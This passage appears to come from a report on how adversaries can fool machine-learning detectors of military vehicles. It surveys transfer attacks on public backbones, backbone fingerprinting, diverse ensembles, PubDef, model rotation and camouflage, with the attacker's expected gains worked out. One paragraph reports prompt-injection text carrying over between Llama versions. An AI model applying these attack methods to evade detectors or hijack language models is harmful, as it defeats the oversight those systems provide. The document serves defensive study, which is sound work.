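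If those differences are small, the loss of 4 to 14 points in Jalwana and colleagues' tests is a reasonable first guess at how much private images would lower a capable attacker's chance of success. A loss of that size would seldom deter an army with a 65% chance of success and a break-even rate of 40%. It could deter one that was already close to breaking even, or one that would not act without a reliable estimate of its chances. To measure the effect, an agency could give the public collections and some photographs of the vehicle to a team without access to its archive, and ask the team to fool the detector without feedback.

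The protection also depends on whether the model was built from a public one. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, used ImageNet photographs and a collection of public CLIP models to calculate a single pattern that fooled other CLIP models, and larger systems built on them, across different datasets and tasks. If an agency trains a public model of this kind further on its classified images, the adversary can begin its attack with the same public model.

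## What adapting a public model hides and what it leaves exposed

How much that public model helps the adversary depends on how much of it remains after the agency's own training. An agency can leave the public backbone unchanged and train a small part on top, or it can retrain every weight until the result has little in common with the original. People call both adapted models, but an attack on the public model carries over to them very differently.

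### Three ways to adapt a model

Suppose an agency downloads a public backbone B, which turns an image *x* into features B(x), and wants to use it to find launchers.

The cheapest method is to freeze the backbone. The agency removes the public model's output layer, which may distinguish a thousand everyday objects, and trains a new one, *h*, on its own images and labels. The adapted model is then

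f(x) = h(B(x)).

Adapting a public model works with very few images. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) started from a public face-recognition model and trained a new output layer to recognise 65 people from ten photographs each. The adapted model was right 93% of the time. A model with the same design but random starting weights did little better than guessing.

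Low-rank adapters alter the backbone slightly. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights W. The agency leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are all it trains:

W′ = W + UV.

If W is 768 × 768, it contains 589,824 numbers. If U is 768 × 8 and V is 8 × 768, the agency trains only 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many. This saves time and memory. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) cites a comparison on a language model with 7 billion weights, where adapters needed about 23 gigabytes of memory and full retraining needed about 60.

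Full retraining starts from the public weights and lets all of them change. As a compromise, an agency can freeze the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, and retrain the later ones. Wang, Yao and colleagues compared the accuracy of these options on unaltered inputs across four tasks.

| Task | New output layer only | Early layers frozen | All weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99% | 98% | 76% |
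| Irises | 88% | 88% | 82% |
| Traffic signs | 63% | 96% | 94% |
| Flowers | 44% | 92% | 96% |

Freezing suited the face task because the backbone had been trained on 2.6 million pictures of other faces. It failed on traffic signs and flowers, where the backbone had been trained on everyday photographs. The pattern isn't perfect, since freezing worked on the iris task and that backbone was also trained on everyday photographs. Satellite images look little like everyday photographs, so an agency has a reason to retrain much of the network.

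But an agency may not have enough images to retrain many layers. When Wang, Yao and colleagues cut the face collection from 90 photographs per person to 50 and retrained two more layers, accuracy fell to 19%, though it stayed at 98% when they retrained only the output layer. An agency with a few dozen pictures of a new launcher may therefore have to retrain only a small part of its model, even if that makes the model less secure.

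### Attacking the backbone alone

When the backbone is frozen, the agency's new output layer receives nothing except features. So the army can look for an altered picture of its launcher, x′, that has the same features as a picture of empty forest, z. If

B(x′) = B(z), then h(B(x′)) = h(B(z)),

and the detector must give the launcher whatever answer it gives the forest. This is true for every possible *h*. The army needs no knowledge of the agency's images, its labels or even its task, because it can do all the calculation on the public backbone. In practice a limited alteration produces only an approximate match, so the attacker makes the two sets of features as close as it can.

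Wang, Yao and colleagues used this method to make the adapted face model mistake one person for another of their choice. It worked 93% of the time, with changes to the images that they could not see. They also tried a standard attack on the public model's final answers, and fewer than 0.3% of those images fooled any of the adapted models.

An attacker who doesn't care which mistake the model makes can alter an image to push its features as far as possible from their original values. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on the public backbone DINOv2. The same alterations cut the accuracy of a classifier built on DINOv2 from 96% to 0.1%, and the score of a model that outlines objects from 81 to 12. A similar attack lowered the score of a system that finds other photographs of the same building from 82 to below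 1. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) also reports damage to captions and depth estimates.

This matters to an agency that builds several tools on one backbone, such as a detector, a program that searches the archive for similar scenes and a caption generator. The agency may count on one tool to catch what the others miss, but a disguise aimed at the backbone could get past all three.

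Researchers have known about this weakness for some time. *Headless Horseman* (2020) lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 40% without using its list of classes, and *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) attacked 14 public backbones without knowing their training data or what they would be used for. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made adapted models give an answer the attacker had chosen. Its average success ranged from 61% to 100%, depending on the image collections the attacker and target used, though the images were tiny and the backbones small. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that tuned language models can also inherit weaknesses from the released model they came from.

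### How much retraining helps

The argument about features holds exactly only if the backbone is frozen. Once the agency changes the backbone's weights, the army's copy is out of date.

Pulfer and colleagues measured how much this helps. They adapted three public transformer backbones in each of the three ways to classify everyday photographs. They then used the original public versions to design alterations to the photographs, based on either the backbone's features or the predictions of an output layer trained on top. The table gives the adapted models' accuracy on the altered photographs, which came from ten easily distinguished categories.

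| Attack | Backbone | Frozen backbone | Low-rank adapters | All weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On features | DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| On features | MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| On features | MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| On final answers | DINOv2 | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| On final answers | MAE | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| On final answers | MSN | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |

Adapters gave almost no protection against the attack, but full retraining stopped most of it. The retrained DINOv2 model scored higher on altered pictures than the frozen one did on clean pictures (90.5%). Pulfer and colleagues don't give the retrained models' clean accuracy in this comparison, so it is unknown how many of their mistakes the attack caused.

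*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study with a less comforting conclusion. The researchers trained 352 models from 21 families of public backbones on four image collections, either retraining all the weights or training only one or three new layers on top. They then attacked each model using surrogates built from the same backbone, in about 20,000 pairings, and varied how much the surrogate's training had in common with the target's.

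Arakelyan and colleagues agree with Pulfer and colleagues on two points. Models with only new top layers were easy to fool, and attacks from surrogates did much worse when the target's owner had retrained everything. When everything had been retrained, it hardly mattered how much the attacker knew about the retraining. But Arakelyan and colleagues also attacked the public backbone's features directly, and they report that this worked nearly as well as having the target itself, however its owner had tuned it. Pulfer and colleagues ran much the same kind of attack and found that full retraining defeated it.

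The size of the disagreement is hard to judge because Arakelyan and colleagues present their success rates by tuning method only as charts. The rates they print are averages for each backbone, which run from 48% to 90% on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and from 25% to 50% on flowers. These averages include pictures that the target would have got wrong anyway, so a poor backbone looks easier to attack than it is. They do print one statistic about tuning, which measures its effect on the uncertainty of the target's answers. Whether the target's owner had retrained all the weights made a large difference to this uncertainty on altered pictures (an F-statistic of 1,239, where a value near 1 means no real difference) but none on unaltered ones.

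Arakelyan and colleagues also compared two attackers to find out how much the backbone helps. One knew every detail of the target's training except the final weights, and built surrogates the same way, changing only how many images the software processed at a time. The other had only the public backbone, and on average did at least as well. The researchers conclude that the backbone's weights are about as useful to an attacker as all the other details of the tuning.

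The well-informed attacker's surrogates started from the same public backbone, so both attackers had it. The experiment therefore shows only that details of the tuning add little for an attacker who already has the backbone. It did not test how well an attacker would do with the details alone. An agency whose backbone is public still gains little by keeping its tuning recipe secret.

### Why the studies disagree

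An older experiment helps to explain the conflict. In *Renofeation*, Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) altered pictures to attack the features of one public backbone, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and tested those pictures on models for five tasks. They counted only pictures that the target model had classified correctly before the attack.

| Task | New output layer only | All weights retrained | Same design trained from scratch |
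|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 96% | 89% | 6% |
| Human actions | 92% | 74% | 6% |
| Indoor scenes | 89% | 55% | 7% |
| Bird species | 96% | 50% | 6% |
| Flowers | 86% | 14% | 3% |

Full retraining therefore removed most of the weakness in one case and hardly any in another. Chin and colleagues found that the attack did worse the more the retrained model differed from the public one, whether they compared weights or features. ImageNet already contains many breeds of dog, so the dog model probably had little to relearn. By this account, an agency's protection depends on how much its model differs from the public one, and unfreezing all the weights allows that difference but doesn't guarantee it.

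Training set size can't fully explain Pulfer and colleagues' better result. Their training set, ImageNet, has over a million pictures, while Chin and colleagues' five collections had between about 2,000 and 12,000 each. But among those five, the flower collection was the smallest and had the lowest success rate.

The size of the alteration probably matters too, because larger alterations usually transfer better. Chin and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 40% of its full range, compared with about 3% in Pulfer and colleagues' tests. Models trained from scratch failed on at most 7% of pictures altered just as heavily, so damage to the pictures alone can't explain the retrained models' failures. Most of the retrained models' weakness must have come from the backbone.

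Fooling a model is also harder when the adversary needs a particular wrong answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues could make a fully retrained flower-recognition model give a particular wrong answer only 1% of the time, but some wrong answer 37% of the time. An army that wants its launcher to pass for anything harmless has an easier task than one that wants a wooden decoy to pass for a launcher.

Pulfer and colleagues add that their attack doesn't survive resizing or flipping the picture. This would be a serious weakness against software that cuts satellite images into tiles, because such software often resizes them, but other attacks on backbones are harder to disrupt. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tried 19 ways of degrading the input, including blur, fog and compression, on a traffic-sign model with a public backbone.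 Even at full strength, none of them brought one attack's success rate below 40%, and several badly damaged the model's ordinary accuracy. Hardening only the new output layer left the average success rate above 50%. Zhou and colleagues say such defences fail because the pictures for the new task differ from those the backbone first learned from, and because retraining the backbone easily damages what it has learned. They argue that the attacks succeed because the backbone's weights change so little during tuning.

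### Two agencies with the same backbone

Suppose two agencies download the same backbone to build launcher detectors. The first has few pictures and uses low-rank adapters, while the second has a large archive and retrains every weight. An army trying to fool the detectors knows which backbone they used. It needs a 40% chance of success to break even, as in the earlier example where preparation cost 1 unit.

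The army can use the public backbone to design a disguise against the lightly adapted detector, and can expect it to work most of the time. In Pulfer and colleagues' tests, models with adapters got between 84% and 95% of the altered pictures wrong. Painting a real vehicle would lower that figure, perhaps by a lot, but it would have to be much lower before the army was better off staying at home. Training on classified images has made the agency's detector more accurate but has given it very little protection against disguises.

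The army can't predict with much confidence how often it would succeed against the fully retrained detector, because Chin and colleagues' success rates for such models ranged from 14% to 89%. If the army treated their five tasks as equally good guides, it would expect to succeed 56% of the time. That is enough when preparation costs 1 unit, but falls short of the 60% it needs when preparation costs 4. For a better estimate, the army would have to judge how much the agency's training had changed the model, which depends on an archive it has never seen. The true rate may well be near the lower end of the range because satellite images differ so much from everyday photographs, but this is a guess, since none of these studies attacked a retrained detector of objects in satellite images.

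The second agency could deliberately try to move its model further from the public one. Chin and colleagues propose starting from random weights and training the network to imitate the public backbone's features imperfectly, with some of them randomly switched off. They report clean accuracy close to that of ordinary retraining and much better resistance to the attack. Zhou and colleagues get good results by carefully hardening the whole network as they retrain it. Full retraining is also not guaranteed to remove sabotage done to the backbone before its release, since *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) shows that such sabotage can survive tuning.

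### Backbones whose weights are closed

The discussion so far has assumed that the army can download the backbone. Many of the strongest commercial models are closed, so customers can send in a picture or a question and get an answer, but the vendor keeps the weights. When an agency adapts a closed model, the army lacks the weights it would need to calculate which pixels to change. Arakelyan, Pulfer and their colleagues gave the attacker the backbone's weights, so their results don't apply directly to closed models.

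The army can still design disguises on open surrogate models, as Jia and colleagues did when they fooled five closed models between 56% and 81% of the time, and then test them on the version that the vendor sells to everyone. But it can't check whether a disguise that fools the public version also fools the agency's.

Whether attacks carry over to an adapted model may depend on how much the agency's use of it differs from the original model's use. The service usually returns only final answers, not features, so the army has to target those answers. Such attacks almost never carried over in Wang, Yao and colleagues' tests, where the adapted models had entirely new labels. They carried over very well to the models with adapters in Pulfer and colleagues' tests, where the labels stayed the same. An agency that tunes a commercial model on its own images but still uses it to describe pictures is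 closer to the case Pulfer and colleagues tested, while a detector with its own list of vehicle types is closer to the one Wang, Yao and colleagues tested.

Wang, Yao and colleagues point out that an attacker could reach a proprietary backbone by posing as a customer who wants to adapt it. If the vendor sells tuning as a service, an army's front company could tune the backbone on the army's own pictures of launchers. The army could then rehearse its deception against this surrogate, although it would never hold the weights.

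Even so, a closed backbone helps the agency because its vendor can refuse customers, limit their queries and record who submits hundreds of pictures of painted trucks. Someone who has downloaded an open model can test disguises on it for years without anyone noticing. The agency loses part of this advantage if the closed model is so similar to open ones that the army can test its disguises on those and seldom needs to query it.

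### Hiding the choice of backbone

An agency that uses a public backbone could refuse to name it. But only a few good backbones exist for any task, so an adversary would have few to guess from, and researchers have shown that a model's behaviour can reveal which one it uses.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, did this with nothing but the target's top answer to each picture. For each candidate backbone they took an ordinary photograph and constructed a second image that had almost the same features in that backbone, though it could look like random noise. They sent both to the target. A target built on that backbone tends to give the two images the same label, while one built on another backbone usually treats them differently. The attacker repeats this with many pairs and picks the candidate with the highest share of matches:

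P = (pairs that received the same label) / (pairs sent).

With seven candidate backbones and 100 pairs for each, Chen and colleagues identified the backbone of all 126 frozen-backbone models they tested. Fifty pairs per candidate were enough, for a total of 2 × 50 × 7 = 700 queries. The method was less reliable when none of the candidates was correct. It rejected all seven for 13 of 18 models built on an eighth backbone, and for 31 of 36 trained from scratch. It also tended to make more mistakes as the target's owner retrained more layers.

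Wang, Yao and colleagues needed only ten pictures per candidate backbone, but also the target's numerical scores. They constructed pictures that made a candidate's features all zero, so a model built on that backbone gave unusually flat scores. The method even distinguished two versions of the same Google model with different weights, but it didn't work on the models whose owners had retrained more than the output layer.

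Light adaptation therefore makes a backbone easier to identify as well as easier to attack. But both methods need the target model's outputs, which the army doesn't get. It has to guess the backbone unless someone with access helps or it learns the name some other way.

Suppose a disguise works 90% of the time if the army designed it on the right backbone and 20% of the time otherwise. With seven equally likely candidates, the army's chance of success is

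(0.90 + 6 × 0.20) / 7 = 0.30,

which is below the 40% it needs. With three candidates the chance is 43%, and the army goes ahead. The candidates are rarely equally likely, though, because agencies want the backbones that do best in public tests, and the army can read the results of those tests too. If it is right about the backbone half the time, it succeeds 55% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that a disguise made for one backbone mostly fails on the others. Pulfer and colleagues found that this was usually true of faint alterations. They then made the alterations about two and a half times as strong and used a better attack, designed on one backbone, iBOT. Accuracy fell to 18%, 14% and 39% on models built on three other public backbones. An army that can paint a whole vehicle can make strong alterations, so it may not need to know which backbone the agency chose.

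## Training models to differ and replacing them regularly

Two detectors with different designs, starting weights and training images can still rely on the same faint textures to recognise a vehicle, because those textures are the easiest clue to learn. One disguise may well fool both. An agency can train its detectors to differ by altering images to fool one model, then training another on those images until it gets them right. It can also rotate its detectors so that a disguise has to fool several versions in turn, but this achieves little if the versions share their weaknesses.

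### Ensembles whose members fail on different images

An ensemble is a group of models that answer together, usually by averaging their scores. If a disguise fools only one member, the group may still get the right answer. Ordinary ensembles give little such protection. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) combined eight small networks trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10. The group labelled 94% of unaltered pictures correctly, but none of those that an attacker had altered using similar ensembles as surrogates. The attacker could change each pixel by about 8/255, and a picture counted as correct only if the group got all 30 of its altered versions right.

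DVERGE trains the members to fail on different images. For a launcher detector, it would work like this:

1. Take a photograph of empty forest and another of a launcher.
2. Alter the forest photograph slightly until its features, in one member of the ensemble, resemble those of the launcher. A person still sees forest, but that member tends to report a launcher.
3. Train every other member to label the altered photograph "forest".
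4. Repeat with new photographs, attacking each member in turn.

In symbols, member fᵢ learns by minimising

Σ L(fᵢ(x′ⱼ), y), summed over all the other members j,

where x′ⱼ is the photograph altered to mislead member j, y is its true label, and L again measures how far an answer is from the correct one. Each member has to be right about the images that mislead its partners, so it has to use different clues. Those clues can still be faint ones. Hardening, by contrast, pushes a model to give up faint clues, which lowers its ordinary accuracy because many of them are informative.

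In a three-member ensemble, 3% to 6% of the attacks that beat one member also beat another, compared with 60% to 70% for an earlier method. Larger ensembles were less reliable. In one with five members, 79% of the attacks that beat one member also beat another, so an agency would have to test every pair.

The table shows the accuracy of eight-member ensembles, with the same pixel limit as before.

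| How the ensemble was trained | No attack | Attack designed on ordinary ensembles | Attack designed on copies trained the same way | Attacker has the ensemble itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91% | 65% | 32% | 11% |
| Hardening | 79% | 75% | Not tested | 49% |
| DVERGE and hardening | 85% | 77% | Not tested | 41% |

An attacker who trained copies with the DVERGE recipe halved the ensemble's accuracy to 32%, which is still much better than zero. This attacker knows the method and lacks only the weights, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes. Training a three-member ensemble took 10.5 hours with DVERGE and one hour without it. The attacker needs that extra time to train the copies, and the agency needs it to train its own models. For the agency, the roughly tenfold increase matters more with a large satellite-image detector than with these small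 networks.

A later method, TRS, is designed to make the members' gradients point in different directions and to keep each member from reacting sharply to small changes. *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) compared TRS and DVERGE, each combined with hardening, with the best single hardened model. Under the most damaging transfer attack in their tests, TRS got 67% of CIFAR-10 pictures right, DVERGE 60% and the single model 69%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, TRS got 39% right and the single model 33%, but DVERGE failed to learn the task. The researchers did not train either ensemble on ImageNet because it required too much computation. Diverse ensembles are therefore promising but may not work at the size an agency needs.

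### A private model trained against public ones

PubDef, the method that Sitawarin and colleagues propose, needs only one model. It trains that model to resist attacks designed on public ones, and makes three assumptions about the attacker:

- The attacker can use any public model for the task as a surrogate, but doesn't have the private model's weights or training data.
- The attacker cannot train or adapt a model of its own.
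- The attacker cannot query the private model many times.

The defender first picks a few public models whose developers trained them in different ways. One might have ordinary training, another hardening, and a third training to cope with blur and noise. The defender alters pictures to fool each of them, then trains the private model *f* to label both the original and the altered pictures correctly:

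minimise L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ L(f(x′ᵢ), y).

Here x′ᵢ is the picture altered to fool public model *i*, and πᵢ is the weight the defender gives that attack. Ordinary hardening requires new attacks on the model throughout its training. PubDef's altered pictures don't depend on the private model, so the defender can prepare them in advance, which roughly halves the training time.

The researchers combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods and reported the private model's accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 combinations. On ImageNet, PubDef was 62% to 63% accurate, compared with 36% for the best earlier defence, a hardened model, and 0% for an undefended model. PubDef also lost little accuracy on unaltered photographs, labelling 78.6% correctly, compared with 80.4% for the undefended model and 63.0% for the hardened one.

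PubDef trained against only three of the public models and one attack method to get this result, but the choice of public models mattered. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the model trained to handle blur and noise, or one of the two hardened models, lowered accuracy under attack by about 30 points. Training against all 24 models raised accuracy by only about one point. An agency that used PubDef would therefore need public models with varied training more than a large number of them.

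PubDef's advantage disappears when the attacker can query the model, as these results for CIFAR-10 show.

| What the attacker does | Accuracy of PubDef | Accuracy of the best hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 85% |
| Uses the most damaging transfer attack | 89% | 69% |
| Queries the model 100 times | 55% | 78% |
| Queries the model 1,000 times | 9% | 67% |

Adding a little random noise as a further defence raised the last PubDef figure to 76% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 93%. An attacker who had PubDef's weights could reduce its accuracy to zero.

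An adversary usually can't query an intelligence agency's model, so PubDef suits an agency better than a company that sells access to its model. But a state can train its own surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a dedicated, well-funded attacker probably could too, and might get past the defence. They did not measure how much accuracy PubDef would then lose. DVERGE's fall from 65% to 32% when the attacker trained copies gives a rough idea of the danger. The PubDef tests also covered only small changes to image files, so they don't show how well it would resist a painted vehicle.

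Later work gives some reason for caution. Ensemble adversarial training, an older method similar to PubDef, also trains one model on attacks designed against a fixed set of others. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), a newer attack fooled three models trained this way between 90% and 96% of the time. That test did not include PubDef, which uses a more deliberate mix of public models. Hardening Serrano and colleagues' deepfake detectors against attacks from several surrogates worked on familiar faces but failed on new ones.

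### Three versions in turn, or all at once

Consider an army with a 55% chance of hiding its launcher from one version of the agency's detector. The launcher has to stay hidden while the agency goes through three versions. If the versions fail independently, the army's chance of success is

0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.17.

If all three make the same mistakes, a disguise that fools one fools the others, and the chance is still 0.55. Real versions will fall somewhere in between. Let *r* be the share of disguises that beat one version and then also beat the next. The chance of beating all three is then roughly

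0.55 × r².

An army that needs a 40% chance to break even would give up if *r* were below about 0.85, so the versions don't have to be fully independent to deter it. But if the agency only retrains the same design on nearly the same images, *r* may well stay above that level.

The agency could also run all three versions on every image and raise an alert if any of them finds a launcher. If the versions were independent, the army's chance of escaping detection would be 17% from the first photograph. But this would also cause more false alarms. If each version wrongly flags 2% of empty tiles, three independent versions will together flag nearly 6%. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested a similar rule on software that detects malicious programs. The rule was one of the hardest defences to evade, but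 it raised far more false alarms than most of the others.

Switching among specialised models can be worse than always using one good model. Before building PubDef, Sitawarin and colleagues trained four models, each to resist attacks from a different public model. When the defender chose among them at random in the best proportions, and the attacker also played its best strategy, the defender was right 73% of the time. A single model trained against all four attacks was right at least 90% of the time against each.

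### Spare models on the shelf

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested a form of rotation that they call shelved models. The agency splits its training data into several parts, trains a model on each and deploys one. If it has good reason to think someone has stolen the deployed weights, it discards that model and deploys another. The stolen model is then only a surrogate for the one in use.

Each shelved model is weaker because it learns from less data. RAND's small CIFAR-10 classifier, trained on all the data, was 18% accurate under a black-box attack. When the data was split three ways, the resulting models were 10% to 12% accurate under the same attack. Shelving therefore makes the agency worse off against an adversary who has stolen nothing.

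It can still pay after a theft, since an attacker with the weights of the full-data model cut its accuracy to 8%. Let *t* be the probability that the attacker has stolen the weights, and take 11% as the accuracy of a shelved model. Shelving and not shelving are equally good when

18(1 − t) + 8t = 11,

which gives t = 0.7. On these figures, splitting the data pays only if the agency thinks a theft is at least 70% likely. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest it only when a white-box attack is very likely. The calculation is also generous to shelving. It assumes that the agency notices the theft in time, and that the stolen model is no better as a surrogate than one the attacker could have built alone. All of these scores are close to the 10% that guessing would achieve, so the exact threshold means little for a real detector.

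The agency could avoid the loss by training its spare on all the data and giving it a different design. In the RAND test described earlier, an attacker with the training data cut the model's accuracy to 10% with knowledge of its design and to 16% without it. Retraining the same design after a theft would therefore help very little. A spare with another design might do better than a shelved model trained on a third of the data.

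The speed of replacement also matters. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem with radio and radar jamming in the Second World War, when each side had to notice that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and field another. They estimate that developing countermeasures to an attack on a model takes days to weeks, and installing a software update takes hours. They don't estimate how long it takes to notice the attack, which depends on luck and on how often people check the model's work.

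### Defences that keep changing

Security researchers use the term "moving target defence" for a system that keeps changing so that attackers cannot study it for long. Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) built one for image classifiers in *Morphence-2.0*. The system makes a pool of ten models from one base model by adding random noise to the weights and retraining each copy on shifted, rotated or otherwise changed pictures. It also hardens some copies against attack. A separate check sends unusual-looking pictures to the hardened copies and the rest to the ordinary ones, and the system gives the most confident model's answer. After 1,000 queries, it replaces the whole pool with a new one.

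To test whether old attacks still work after the models are replaced, Amich and colleagues let an attacker query the first pool of models until it found pictures that fooled them, then tried those pictures on four later pools. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 87% of the repeated attacks failed, but on CIFAR-10 only 21% did. In the formula above, *r* would be about 0.13 for MNIST and 0.79 for CIFAR-10. With an *r* of 0.79, an army with a 55% chance of fooling one version would have a 34% chance of fooling three.

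The CIFAR-10 result may understate the benefit of replacement. Morphence-2.0 got 17% to 21% of those pictures wrong with no attack and 25% to 30% wrong under this one, so many of the pictures that kept fooling later pools were probably ones the models would have got wrong anyway. But the copies were also very alike, since they came from the same base model. In a test without hardening, attacks made with a simple one-step method carried over from one copy to another 86% of the time, only slightly less often than the 95% when all the copies were retrained on the same pictures.

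Rashid and Such tested four moving defences, including the original version of Morphence, on two collections of Android programs and one of Windows programs. One of their attackers sent the defence up to about 1,500 programs and used the answers to train four different kinds of surrogate, including a decision tree and a neural network. It then used only altered programs that fooled at least three of the four. These programs evaded a defence up to 96% of the time on each Android collection and up to 42% of the time on the Windows collection, where the attacker could make fewer kinds of change.

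Another attacker had the defence's training data and used transfer attacks without querying the defence. An army would be in a similar position because it gets no answers from the enemy's model, though its data would be worse. This attacker evaded the moving defences at least 55% of the time on one Android collection and mostly more than 80% of the time on the other. On the Windows collection, it evaded the weaker defences more than 95% of the time but could not evade StratDef, which chooses among models of different families.

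Part of the problem was that some of these defences rarely changed the model they used. One kept using the same model because its calculations always ranked that model best. Another made new models only when it was idle. Against three of the four defences, a program that had evaded the defence once evaded it in all 100 attempts. StratDef was less predictable, and programs that had evaded it succeeded again between 53% and 95% of the time on average, depending on the collection.

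An attacker can also work out the replacement schedule. Rashid and Such sent Morphence the same program thousands of times, watched for the answer to change, and inferred that it replaced its models after 1,000 queries or fewer. They recommend changing models at set times or at random, so that users' activity doesn't determine when they change, and designing the system as if its settings will leak. They also recommend combining different types of model, such as neural networks and random forests (large groups of decision trees).

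An agency's closest equivalent might be to alternate between a convolutional network and a transformer, because attacks designed on the first often fail on the second. Rashid and Such's success rates are a poor guide to results with launchers, though. Their models took each program as input in the form of a list of yes-or-no features, and the attacker changed entries in that list, which is much easier than repainting a vehicle.

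An agency also has to replace the right part of its system, and changing the classifier looks more useful than changing the filters that clean a picture before the classifier receives it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested eight such filters, some of which blurred or compressed the picture while others redrew it with image-generating models. The classifier stayed the same throughout, and the attacker had a copy. An attack designed with a ninth filter got past the other eight between 58% and 96% of the time, although it changed no pixel by more than 4/255. An agency whose classifier had leaked would therefore gain little by switching among such filters. Attacks with the same limit transferred between hardened classifiers with different architectures only about 6% of the time on average.

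*MAPE* (2026) presents a filter that can protect different classifiers without retraining. This would reduce the agency's work whenever it replaced its classifier. But the filter would then stay the same across versions of the classifier, so an adversary who obtained it could prepare for all of them.

### Updates when the adversary gets no answers

Attacks can still work after an update if the developer builds the new model much like the old one. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tested text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, which could endanger a model that summarises intercepted documents. The researchers designed the text on a version of Llama 3 trained to resist such attacks. The same text worked 64% of the time on a similarly defended version of the newer Llama 3.1. Text designed on models from the Mistral and Qwen families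 never worked.

Updates to closed models don't reliably stop attacks either. One of the image attacks described earlier worked better on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6. Its designers used public surrogates and didn't fit it to either version. An army without feedback would have to work the same way.

Such an army's chance of success depends on how closely its surrogates resemble whichever detector the agency is using. If the agency replaces one version with another of the same kind, that chance stays about the same, and the army can keep its surrogates and its disguise. The earlier argument that each attempt takes more work under rotation mostly fails here, because it depends on a new model forcing the adversary to start again.

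Rotating models adds almost nothing against a deception that lasts one afternoon, such as driving a launcher from one forest to another, because the adversary faces only one version. Rotation helps more if the launcher has to stay in the open for months. It also helps if the adversary slowly learns about the detector from a spy or from the pattern of air strikes, as long as the agency replaces the model before the adversary can use what it has learned.

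An agency that stores its photographs can also run each new version of its detector on them, so a disguise that worked in March has to fool next year's detector as well. A late discovery won't prevent a surprise attack, but it may show where the army keeps its launchers and what its disguise looks like, and the agency can then train the next version to recognize it. Zhang and colleagues tested such retraining on simulated radar images. Metal reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32, and retraining the detector on vehicles with reflectors brought it back to 56.

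## Deception that works whatever the model

Besides painting a launcher with a pattern designed on a surrogate, the army can throw a net over it, park a wooden copy in the next clearing or light smoke generators when a satellite is due. These are forms of model-independent deception, meaning any disguise or false signal that an adversary can make without calculating anything on a model. Other examples are blurring a picture, adding static to a radio call and covering a vehicle with material unlike anything in detectors' training data.

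A secret model makes the calculation on a surrogate less accurate. If a net works nearly as well as a calculated pattern, the army can skip the calculation, and the agency gains little from keeping its model secret.

### How a cheap alternative limits what secrecy adds

Take the earlier example, where a successful deception gains the army 10 units and a failed one loses it 5. A computed disguise that costs 1 unit and works 65% of the time brings in 3.75 units on average. Suppose a net costs half a unit and works half the time. It brings in

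0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 = 2 units.

If secrecy makes the computed disguise useless, the army switches to the net and is 1.75 units worse off, but it still goes ahead with the deception. Secrecy can never reduce an adversary's expected gain by more than the difference between its best computed attack on a known model and its best model-independent attack. If the net worked only 30% of the time, the army would expect to lose 1 unit by using it, and secrecy could then deter the deception altogether.

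The argument has three premises:

1. Some cheap method works often enough to be worth using.
2. It works about as well when the model is secret.
3. The agency can't quickly learn to see through it.

### How well nets, static and blur work

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested ordinary camouflage against a detector adapted from a public model. They trained it on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged, then tested it on real vehicles under branches, nets and multi-spectral covers, which are made to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Its mean average precision fell from 86.6 to 56.8, although nobody had designed the camouflage to defeat this detector.

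Despite that drop, the detector may still have found the vehicles, since its main difficulty was telling similar ones apart. The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground. Confusing similar vehicles would matter more to an agency that has to distinguish a launcher from a truck than to one that has an analyst check every vehicle it finds in a forest.

Alecci and colleagues compared six simple changes, such as blur, noise and a black square, with seven computed attacks in eight situations, which makes 336 comparisons for each task. The simple change beat the computed attack 79 times on bikes and motorbikes, 81 times on cats and dogs, and 101 times on men and women. Most of these wins came where the surrogate and target had different architectures.

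These counts make the simple changes look better than they were, because they include wins over weak computed attacks that a competent adversary would not choose. The simple changes were generally weak, and the best computed attack usually beat them. The most effective simple change, the black square, also altered the pictures most. A tarpaulin does much the same thing to a vehicle, so an army needn't worry about the size of the alteration as long as the covered vehicle doesn't look suspicious.

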